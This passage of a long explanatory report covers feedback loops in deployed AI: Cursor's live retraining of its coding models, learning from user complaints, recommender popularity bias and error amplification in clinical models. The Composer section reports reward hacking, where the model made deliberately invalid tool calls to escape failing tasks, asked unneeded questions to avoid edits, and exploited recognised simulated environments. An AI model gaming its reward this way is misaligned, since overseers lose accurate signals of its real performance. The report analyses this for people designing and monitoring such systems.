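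The 21% fall in suggestions and the 28% rise in acceptance rate are Cursor's own figures, and the company did not describe in its announcement how it compared the old and new models.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

Cursor trains Composer, its assistant for whole coding tasks, mostly in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect a simulated environment and then uses tricks that earn reward there.

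Cursor therefore also trains its model on live use, in a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

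The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, for the same reason as with Tab. The rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, users of one version might have wanted longer explanations. If Cursor kept training on their reactions after later versions had started to explain more, the model could become far too wordy.

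In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, in which some users got the retrained model and others did not, the share of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users wait for a response fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures too, without giving the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. All three changes are improvements, but the two related to quality are small.

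Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

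In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. This hack was harder to recognise because users want such questions when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

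Both hacks seem to follow from the same arithmetic as Tab's 25% threshold. Tab scores zero for silence, so it does best to stay silent when a suggestion would lose points on average. Broken calls and unnecessary questions similarly let Composer avoid hard tasks, but Cursor intended only Tab's silence. Anyone designing a reward should list every way the system can avoid the task and decide what each should earn.

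Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This argument is only partly convincing, because even if users notice, their annoyance has to affect the reward or come to the attention of someone who investigates. In the case of the clarifying questions, monitoring exposed the hack, which an operator watching only the reward could have mistaken for progress.

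The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) claims that training a video recommender directly on user feedback reduces reward hacking compared with training it on a reward model, a second model that predicts the feedback. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.610% with direct feedback and 0.537% with the reward model. With direct feedback, the system can no longer exploit the reward model's wrong predictions. But an operator still has to write the rules that turn behaviour into a number, and Composer's hacks exploited rules of this kind.

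Live training is also an inefficient way to teach a model. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, explains that a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results, but gets only one attempt with a real user. A bad attempt also spoils that user's work, whereas in a simulation it only wastes some computing time. Cassano adds that the model must already be good before live training can start, because people will not use a bad one or give it feedback.

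### Learning from the user's next message

Cursor's live loop reduces each reaction to a number, which discards any explanation in a follow-up message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on such messages without turning them into scores. The method relies on the fact that models can often correct an answer after reading a complaint about it.

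Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "yes" and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. A method called self-distillation then gives the same model the original question together with the complaint, and calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each word of its first answer. "Yes" is still likely, but the extra words no longer are. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities, so that next time it is more likely to stop after "yes" without the complaint. The method gets its name because the model with the complaint acts as the teacher of the same model without it.

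The training signal for each token is the logarithm of a ratio, the token's probability with the complaint divided by its probability without it. If a token's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06, the ratio is 0.1 and the signal is about −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are about equal and the signal is near zero, as happened in the researchers' examples when a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. The method therefore doesn't need a separate step for finding complaints, which was a weak point when Liu and colleagues trained on the same kind of data.

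The researchers trained four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, on 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat that an earlier project had filtered for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. The other two models mostly made small gains.

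Filtering still helped. Qwen3-8B trained on a random sample of WildChat gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A conventional alternative, training the model to imitate the answers in the filtered conversations, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This is unsurprising given that users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations.

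These results make it more plausible that complaints can improve a model in general, which Liu and colleagues' experiments had left in doubt. The gains were modest, however, ranging from 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval. The logged answers came from older GPT models, so this part of the study did not test a model learning live from reactions to its own answers.

The researchers did run such a loop with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with one who wanted short, casual answers for beginners, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95%. When another simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Real users would probably take longer, because the simulated ones commented on style after every answer. The same language model played the user and judged the results,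 with instructions to ignore whether the answers were correct. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt quickly to someone's taste, but not whether it stays accurate.

How far such feedback spreads depends on which weights the operator changes. One user's preference for short answers affects everyone if the model is shared, but only that user if each person has a separate copy or a small personal add-on to the model. This matters because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. It therefore also treats a user's repeated requests for answers that break the safety rules as feedback.

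Cursor uses a closely related method but supplies the comments itself. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a session with hundreds of tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist. The final reward hardly reflects this one error, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and trains the model to behave at that point as it would with the reminder. Because Cursor writes these hints, users can't manipulate the model through them, but the hints can correct only the problems that Cursor has thought to look for.

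### Periodic retraining

The slowest method is to collect feedback for weeks, train a new version and test it before the full release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of these came out after the public launch in July 2024, about one every five weeks. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Meta's goal was more engagement, and the tests do not establish that users were better off.

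The slower pace made it possible to control whose feedback counted. Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of the training conversations at 3%, however popular the character was. They also relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared alternative responses, because the signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five of these signals, including hearts, thumbs and written comments. Only the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes were reliable enough to use, and only for selecting training examples. Cursor can rely much more on user behaviour, probably because keeping a piece of code is stronger evidence that it is useful than continuing a chat is that a reply was good.

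A long cycle also allows checks before any user sees the new version. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and scored the responses with their heart predictor. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rates at which real users later gave hearts, so Meta could stop a release that was likely to receive fewer hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on the heart predictor. A model that has been may score highly only because it has learned to say goodbye. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

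A shared update can affect users who gave none of the feedback behind it. Dong and colleagues trained Tencent's coding assistant on code that the company's own developers had kept, then gave it to outside customers. Acceptance among these customers was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for a version trained without this feedback. Any bad habits in the developers' corrections would have reached the customers in the same way.

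Tencent's project also had to teach its model when to make no suggestion, and did so through the mix of training examples. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten with code worked best, and a higher proportion of empty answers made the model too reluctant to make suggestions. The equivalent choice in Cursor's system is the penalty for a rejected suggestion. Tencent could adjust its mix between versions and compare the results, which is harder when the model changes several times a day.

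### Choosing how fast to update

A faster loop gives the model fresher data but leaves less time to find out what each update has done. A test as long as Meta's would span 33 of Composer's five-hour cycles. An operator updating that often can run a long test of the whole process by keeping some users on an old version, but it can't test every version for that long.

The amount of traffic sets another limit. In Meta's test of hearts, a million prompts per version were barely enough to detect a 9.7% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. A smaller service that relied on such a rare signal might need months to detect the same change, and if it updated every few hours, it would be reacting mostly to noise.

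Automated tests are quick enough for a short cycle, but they only cover failures that somebody has anticipated. A model that asks too many questions might still pass a coding benchmark in which every task is clear. Operators should also track simple measures of behaviour, such as how often the system edits, refuses, asks questions or stays silent, and pause releases when one of these rates changes sharply without a known reason.

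A shared model should not be updated until the slowest signal needed to judge the current version has arrived. If serious faults in code usually surface within two days, a team that updates every five hours will release nine more versions before it can judge the first. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen its release cycle again as the assistant takes on longer tasks. Changes that affect only one person can be made much faster, particularly if that person can see and reverse them.

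However often it updates the model, the operator should keep earlier versions ready to restore. Restoring the old weights removes the fault from the model but leaves the faulty version's data in the log, so the operator should also exclude that data from the next round of training. Frequent releases also mean that users have to keep relearning when the system is right. A new service would do better to start with a release cycle of weeks and shorten it only after its checks have caught a few bad versions before release.

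## How feedback loops concentrate attention on popular items

A feedback loop can concentrate attention on popular items even when every update works as intended. A recommender collects most of its data on the items it already shows. If it treats clicks on those items as evidence of quality, early popularity brings more exposure, which brings more clicks. The result is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' preferences justify.

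### Two equally good articles

Suppose a news site has two equally good articles, A and B, with one click each. It shows each visitor one of them, chosen with a probability equal to that article's share of all clicks so far. Visitors who see A are as likely to click as visitors who see B, so the probability that the next click goes to A equals A's current share.

The probability that A gets all of the next three clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A can get exactly two of them in three orders, each with probability 1/12, which also adds up to 1/4. The same is true with A and B swapped, so all four splits are equally likely. For n new clicks, each order in which A gets k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so every split has probability 1/(n + 1).

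In the long run, A's share of the clicks is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. A's share ends above 90% in one run in ten, and B's does in another one in ten, so in one run in five, one article gets over 90% of the clicks without being any better than the other. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who described it as drawing a coloured ball at random from an urn, then putting it back with another of the same colour.

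Early clicks affect the articles' shares most. The first new click moves A's share from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the articles had each started with ten clicks, the chance of either ending above 90% would be less than one in 100,000. Most of the people who clicked on A never saw B, so they weren't choosing between the two. But a visitor who learns that 9,000 of 10,000 clicks went to A will probably conclude that A is better.

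A site that always displays the article with the most clicks produces a more extreme result. It picks at random while the articles are tied, and whichever gets the first new click stays on display permanently, even if it is the worse article. If 10% of visitors who see A click on it and 20% of those who see B do, A still gets the first click in a third of runs (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2)).

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a general method for predicting where such processes end up, which compares an item's chance of getting the next click with its current share. In the Pólya urn the two are always equal, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and early luck persists. If B is twice as likely to attract a click and the site shows articles in proportion to past clicks, B's chance at a 50% share is 67%. Its chance exceeds its share at every share between 0% and 100%,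 so B will eventually take nearly all the clicks, although a bad start can delay this. Proportional exposure therefore gives a better article a chance to overtake an early leader, which it would not have if the site always showed the leader.

Attention can also concentrate without a recommender, because people copy one another. In one of Franchini's examples, two products compete, and each customer looks at three random past purchases and follows the majority with probability p. Below p = 5/6, the market returns to an even split. Above it, one product gains a lasting lead, about 85% to 15% at p = 0.9. An item on a real platform may be popular because of quality, the recommender, imitation or luck, and click counts alone are not enough to separate these causes.

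Many systems use popularity only to make a shortlist. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) models this as a variant of the urn in which items with a higher popularity rank are more likely to reach the user, who then picks the highest-quality one. The user can therefore choose a good item only when it makes the shortlist.

### How to measure concentration

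Researchers use four main measures, and the results can differ depending on which one they choose.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally clicks or purchases are spread across items. It equals the sum of the absolute differences in count between all ordered pairs of items, divided by twice the average count times the square of the number of items. It is 0 when every item gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one item out of many gets everything. Four items with 70, 10, 10 and 10 clicks have a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

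Aggregate diversity, or catalogue coverage, is the percentage of items that appear in at least one user's recommendations. Similarity between two users is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and five of those are the same, their index is 5/15, or 0.33.

Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are. Several of the studies below measure it with a Gini coefficient over the items that person has consumed, where a lower number means more diversity. The coefficient measures how evenly the person's consumption is spread across those items, not how many items there are. For example, someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, the most diverse result possible, while someone who buys coffee eleven times and nine other products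 once each scores 0.45, despite buying five times as many different products.

Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. If 100 people each read a different magazine and then all switch to the same five, everyone reads more widely, but at least 95 magazines lose all their readers. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

### Early simulations

Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a live platform, so most simulate one. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and added ten new items at every step. Each user had fixed tastes, knew about 98% of an item's value in advance, and chose one item per step. Users would choose the item in tenth place over the item in first place only if it looked more than six times as attractive.

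The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one based on everyone's true tastes. In one version of the experiment, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. In the other, they retrained it at every step on data that its own recommendations had influenced. They then paired each user with the most similar user, according to the recommender, and measured how much more the two users' choices overlapped than under ideal recommendations.

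After a single round of training, the extra overlap was small and soon faded. With repeated training it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, but users' enjoyment of their choices did not rise to match. The users who lost the most enjoyment generally had the most extra overlap. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model that summarises everyone with a few numbers represents them poorly. Their losses could go unnoticed if satisfaction is only measured as an average across users.

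They also found that two recommenders could make users about equally similar to one another but concentrate consumption to different degrees. Matrix factorisation, which learns patterns from all users' behaviour, spread consumption less evenly across items than content filtering, which matches users to items by their attributes.

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation with new software and ran 400 trials per recommender. They found the same general pattern, including the much larger effect of repeated training. The original description left several details unspecified, so they tried different interpretations until they found the one whose results most resembled the original. This makes the replication a weaker independent check, despite the large number of trials.

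In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop starting with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the recommenders were retrained on the enlarged data. The average popularity of recommended films rose for all three, and aggregate diversity fell.

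They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the log holds D ratings of films with an average popularity of P, and users add K ratings of recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ. The new average is P + Kθ/(D + K). With a million old ratings and 6,000 new ones, a round raises the average by only 0.6% of θ, but the average keeps rising each round, assuming that recommended films stay more popular than the average film in the log.

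The effect was stronger for women, who made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues compared the mix of genres in each person's profile with the mix at the start, and found that women's profiles changed more than men's. Women's profiles also moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The simulation changed only the recorded tastes, not what anyone really liked. If a real system behaved this way, a woman who opened her profile would see accurately what the system had stored, but it would describe her tastes poorly.

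Popularity bias can appear at the first recommendation rather than build up gradually. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) sent artificial users into a large production system with millions of items. These users had no preferences and chose at random from the recommendations, so any trend came from the system. Each began with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommendation they took was about 33 percentile points higher. Popularity then drifted down slightly on average, although it rose for 41% of users, and was at the 83rd percentile after 50 steps.

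The system in that test updated its profile of each user but did not retrain its shared model. Together with Chaney and colleagues' comparison, this suggests that a recommender can favour popular items from the first recommendation, and that this bias grows gradually, mainly through repeated training on the recommender's own results. An operator who examines only one session would miss that growth.

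### Purchases, music and city venues

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. They tested eight recommenders that retrained every month, and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%. The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated person takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

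In the Amazon data, higher adoption generally concentrated purchases. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. With the same recommender, for example, coffee purchases rose 36% when adoption increased from 20% to 80%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between shoppers. In the music data, collective concentration changed little and similarity rose by 15% at most. The most popular tracks gained plays, but mainly from people who already listened to them.

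Individual consumption seemed to become more diverse. In the final month, people who followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly than those who followed fewer. The difference was small in shopping and large in music. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), had reported this in Amazon data as an increase in individual diversity, mostly among medium and heavy buyers.

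In the newer paper, the researchers also followed people over time at a fixed adoption rate. Individual diversity fell month after month with every recommender and in both datasets. Higher adoption gave people a more diverse starting point but did not stop the decline. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain is illusory.

That conclusion goes too far. Diversity fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the decline must have other causes as well. One is probably the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of the options from a person's own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone. Another may be the measure, which covers a person's whole history and tends to rise as repeat purchases accumulate. Comparing people with high and low adoption at the same date better isolates the effect of recommendations,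 and in that comparison the gain remained after two years.

A better reason to doubt the gain is that people may not be trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that SpectralCF made music listening more even without bringing more listeners to less popular artists. People redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. An operator who wants to encourage discovery should therefore measure both evenness and the number of new items people try.

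*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) found a similar split between individual and collective diversity in simulated visits to restaurants, shops and other places in New York. The simulations used data from 1,083 people and retrained the recommenders weekly. At full adoption of a recommender called MultiVAE, the individual Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so each person spread their visits more evenly. But the collective Gini rose by 47% to 0.70, as visits became concentrated in a small set of popular places. Results for Tokyo were close to these.

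The choice of recommender could reverse the collective effect. ItemKNN, an older method that suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, reduced the collective Gini in New York by about 7%. The same method can also affect collective concentration differently in different settings.

| Recommender | Amazon purchases | Last.fm listening | New York venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Modest change, with more purchases of niche items | Less concentrated than with the other recommenders | About 7% lower at full adoption |
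| BPR, a form of matrix factorisation | Sharp rise | Mild change | Slightly lower, except at full adoption |
| SpectralCF | Rise from 0.71 to 0.95 | Mild change | Not tested |
| MultiVAE | Not tested | Not tested | 47% higher at full adoption |

A recommender's catalogue coverage before the feedback loop starts may give early warning of concentration. In Barlacchi and colleagues' initial tests on the Amazon data, the three recommenders that later concentrated purchases most sharply covered only 2%, 4% and 7% of the items, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. The most accurate recommender on that data also had the widest coverage, so accuracy did not require concentration. But ItemKNN, which had the best record on concentration, was among the least accurate, so an operator can't choose a method on that record alone. Eight recommenders on one dataset are too few to establish a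 rule, but coverage is easy to check before release.

### When tastes change too

The loop changes what people choose and what the system records about them, and it may also change what they like. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analyse this possibility for matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the user will like the item.

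In one model of this feedback loop, people's liking for items that already suit them rises a little above what the system predicts, and their liking for items that don't suit them falls a little below it. Suppose an item has a score of 0.5, which means a predicted 62% chance of a like. Under the model's formula, the true chance for a moderately impressionable user is 79%. The system receives more likes than predicted and raises its estimate. But if the estimate reaches 79%, the true chance rises to about 85%, and the system has to adjust again. For disliked items, the same process lowers the estimate.

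Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the variety of items, this process has no stable resting point. The updates would stop only for a user with no preferences, and a user with even a slight preference moves further from that state with each update. In their simulations, the predicted chance that a user would like an item moved towards either 0 or 1. Recommendations also narrowed towards items that had matched the user's initial profile, and did so faster when the system favoured high scores more strongly.

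The proof depends heavily on how the researchers model taste. They define a user's true preference as always slightly beyond the system's current estimate, so the estimate can never catch up. Real people also get bored, or take up new interests because of a friend or a new job. The proof shows that amplification can happen if exposure strengthens taste in this way, but not how often amplification happens.

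They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 people in each group. Videos with borderline nudity had made up at least a quarter of each person's recommendations, on average over a week. For one group, the system cut the scores of these videos to a tenth. Those users saw progressively fewer of them, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the system had been showing them too many of these videos. But the experiment did not measure whether their tastes had shifted, and the result could have been the same if they had never much liked the videos.

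User controls for correcting or clearing the record can repair the damage if a feedback loop has distorted only that record, but a user whose taste the loop has changed may rebuild the same profile within days.

### How far to trust the simulations

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues describe any such simulation result as "a statement about a model and not a real platform" in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*. Three assumptions affect the results most.

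The first concerns whether people follow recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers follow them at a fixed rate regardless of their quality, and Mansoury and colleagues' film viewers choose only from what the system recommends. Real people can search, ask a friend or leave. The loop will weaken if they follow recommendations less as these become repetitive, and strengthen if they follow them more out of habit.

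The retraining schedule is another assumption, but the findings seem less sensitive to it. Mauro and colleagues got similar results with daily and weekly retraining. Whether a system trains on responses to its own recommendations may therefore matter more than how often it retrains. If that holds for real platforms, retraining less often would do little to limit concentration.

Assumptions about how people choose without a recommender matter just as much, because they set the baseline. In Mauro and colleagues' model, someone who has visited ten places returns to one of them 63% of the time when choosing independently. Compared with such repetitive behavior, almost any list of suggestions will increase individual diversity. The same recommender could look restrictive if the model assumed that people explore more on their own.

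The studies are hard to combine because they measure similarity between users differently. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the most similar other user, while Barlacchi and colleagues averaged over all pairs of users. A recommender that sorted people into tight groups with different tastes could raise the first measure and lower the second.

Field evidence is mixed. In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015) used a model to predict that long-term use of recommendations helps create extremely popular items. They supported this with measurements of how popularity inequality changed over time in real systems, but these measurements can't rule out other causes, such as the imitation in Franchini's example. Barlacchi and colleagues' review of online experiments includes studies in which people explored more while overall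 demand became more concentrated, and others in which recommendations narrowed individual choices. A field experiment on Spotify is among those that point to less diverse listening.

Ordinary A/B tests can't reliably show how much feedback loops concentrate attention, because the two groups usually share a catalogue and a model. Extra clicks on popular items in the test group can then affect the control group's recommendations too, as may have happened in the sleep campaign. This shrinks the measured difference between the groups even as attention becomes more concentrated across the whole platform. Lucherini and colleagues argue that field studies in general have a related limitation, because a platform and its users develop together over a long period and researchers can't observe that in a snapshot.

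Better evidence would probably require using separate models for whole regions or catalogues, randomly varying the recommender between them, and tracking the results for months. Few people outside the companies could run such a test. Mauro and colleagues note that the European Union published its detailed rules for giving approved researchers access to platform data only in July 2025. They knew of no outside study that had yet measured the full feedback loop experimentally for recommenders of places to visit.

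## How feedback loops reinforce errors and flattery

Popularity bias distributes attention badly among items that may all be good. Feedback loops can also make the recommendations themselves worse, either because users accept wrong recommendations and the operator records them as correct, or because training rewards answers for pleasing users. In both cases, the operator's measurements may improve while the system gets worse.

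### How accepted errors become training data

Suppose an assistant suggests a category for each of 1,000 insurance claims, and 100 of its suggestions are wrong. Staff review the suggestions, accept all the correct ones, fix 50 of the wrong ones and accept the other 50. The company records the final categories as correct. When it later scores the assistant against these records, 950 suggestions match, so the assistant appears to be 95% accurate when it is actually 90% accurate.

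The apparent error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people correct (10% × 50% = 5%). Measured accuracy therefore depends on the staff's trust as well as the assistant's quality. If staff come to trust the assistant more and accept 80% of its errors, its measured accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, although the assistant hasn't changed. A manager might take the higher figure as a reason to check less.

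Retraining on these records may help at first, because the 50 corrections teach the assistant to avoid mistakes the staff noticed. But the 50 accepted errors teach it to repeat mistakes the staff missed. If the staff keep missing the same kinds of error, the assistant could eventually match the records almost perfectly and still be wrong in the 5% of cases where people are least likely to notice.

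A gain in accuracy can hide a growing bias. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers repeatedly retrained image classifiers as the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, some of them labelled by the models. Thanks to the extra data, average accuracy rose by 2.4% when the models labelled 50% of the new images and by 1.6% when they labelled 80%. Over the same 90 rounds, the models became more likely to label too many images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when they supplied more of the labels.

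The 50% acceptance rate in the insurance example is only an illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis and other work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

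### Clinical models that change their own labels

In medicine, acting on a wrong prediction can change what happens to the patient, so even an accurate record of the outcome may support the mistake. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays and a model that predicted which patients would die. A doctor who believed a false prediction of death might switch the patient from treatment to palliative care. The patient would then die, and the prediction would look correct. The simulation therefore changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever the doctor followed such a prediction.

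The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted death for one in five patients who would survive. After each update, the researchers reset its threshold to keep the rate at 20% in the accumulated records. But these records now included some of the model's mistakes as correct labels. On a separate set of patients with unaltered labels, the false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable. A hospital that monitored only the AUC and the false positive rate in its own records would therefore have missed the increase.

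The simulated doctors' trust in the model made a large difference. When they followed it only some of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly. In another version, their trust fell as the false positive rate rose, which helped with one type of model but not with another. This version was also optimistic, because it based trust on the model's errors in the unaltered data, while real doctors would judge the model partly by outcomes it had helped to cause.

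In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where half of the false positives were corrected before becoming labels, with a model that had a 10% rate and no corrections. Both initially added about the same number of wrong labels, but the first model held up considerably better over the years. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate by removing only borderline mistakes, whereas the simulated corrections were spread at random over all of them. Real users probably help less than this, since they are more likely to miss errors that look plausible.

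Complex neural networks got worse faster than simple models when the false positive rate was high, because they learned the wrong labels more thoroughly. Updating the models more often made little difference as long as the original data stayed in the training set, but it did harm when new records replaced old ones. The wrong labels were also hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three detection methods tested did better than chance.

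Both papers are mostly worst-case studies. Later work with a real hospital system suggests the damage can be slower. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They followed up 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and chart reviews, then used the results to set up a simulation. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the effects added up.

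The labels in that study are wrong in the opposite direction. If staff respond to a correct alert and prevent the deterioration, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the most useful models may therefore appear the least accurate.

They also give a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers a form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. The hospital cannot tell from outcomes alone whether a patient died as predicted or because of the prediction, or whether an alert was a false alarm or led to a rescue.

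Faulty labels can distort studies of reliance too. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to check 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI had learned from the labels of the same public collection as the X-rays. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and found 23 too uncertain to classify. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

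If the AI had learned an error from the collection, a student who copied that error would have counted as right under the original labels. But dropping nearly half of the images made any benefit harder to detect, and the panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images. The study therefore shows that the choice of labels can change the conclusion, but not which set is better.

### When people absorb a model's bias

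Using a biased system can also change how people judge things for themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. The correct answer was "more sad" for exactly half of the groups, but participants chose it 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

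The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, with only 63% of them correct. When a model can't predict individual answers well, it can match more of them by favouring the more common one. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and the labels are otherwise random, a model that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, and no other strategy can be expected to do better. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on labels like these, and it answered "sad" every time. A model trained on accurate labels with the same small bias did not exaggerate it.

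Next, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and decided whether to change theirs. They switched in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also shifted toward "more sad". They picked it 49.9% of the time before working with the model and 61% of the time by the last block of trials.

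Another group, which saw answers from people instead of a model, changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements and did not drift. People who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person ended at 55%, as did people who saw human answers labelled as an AI's. Both the model's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI therefore seem to have mattered.

In a separate task with moving dots, participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, but the measured influence was the same. Participants learned from the accurate algorithm, which cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

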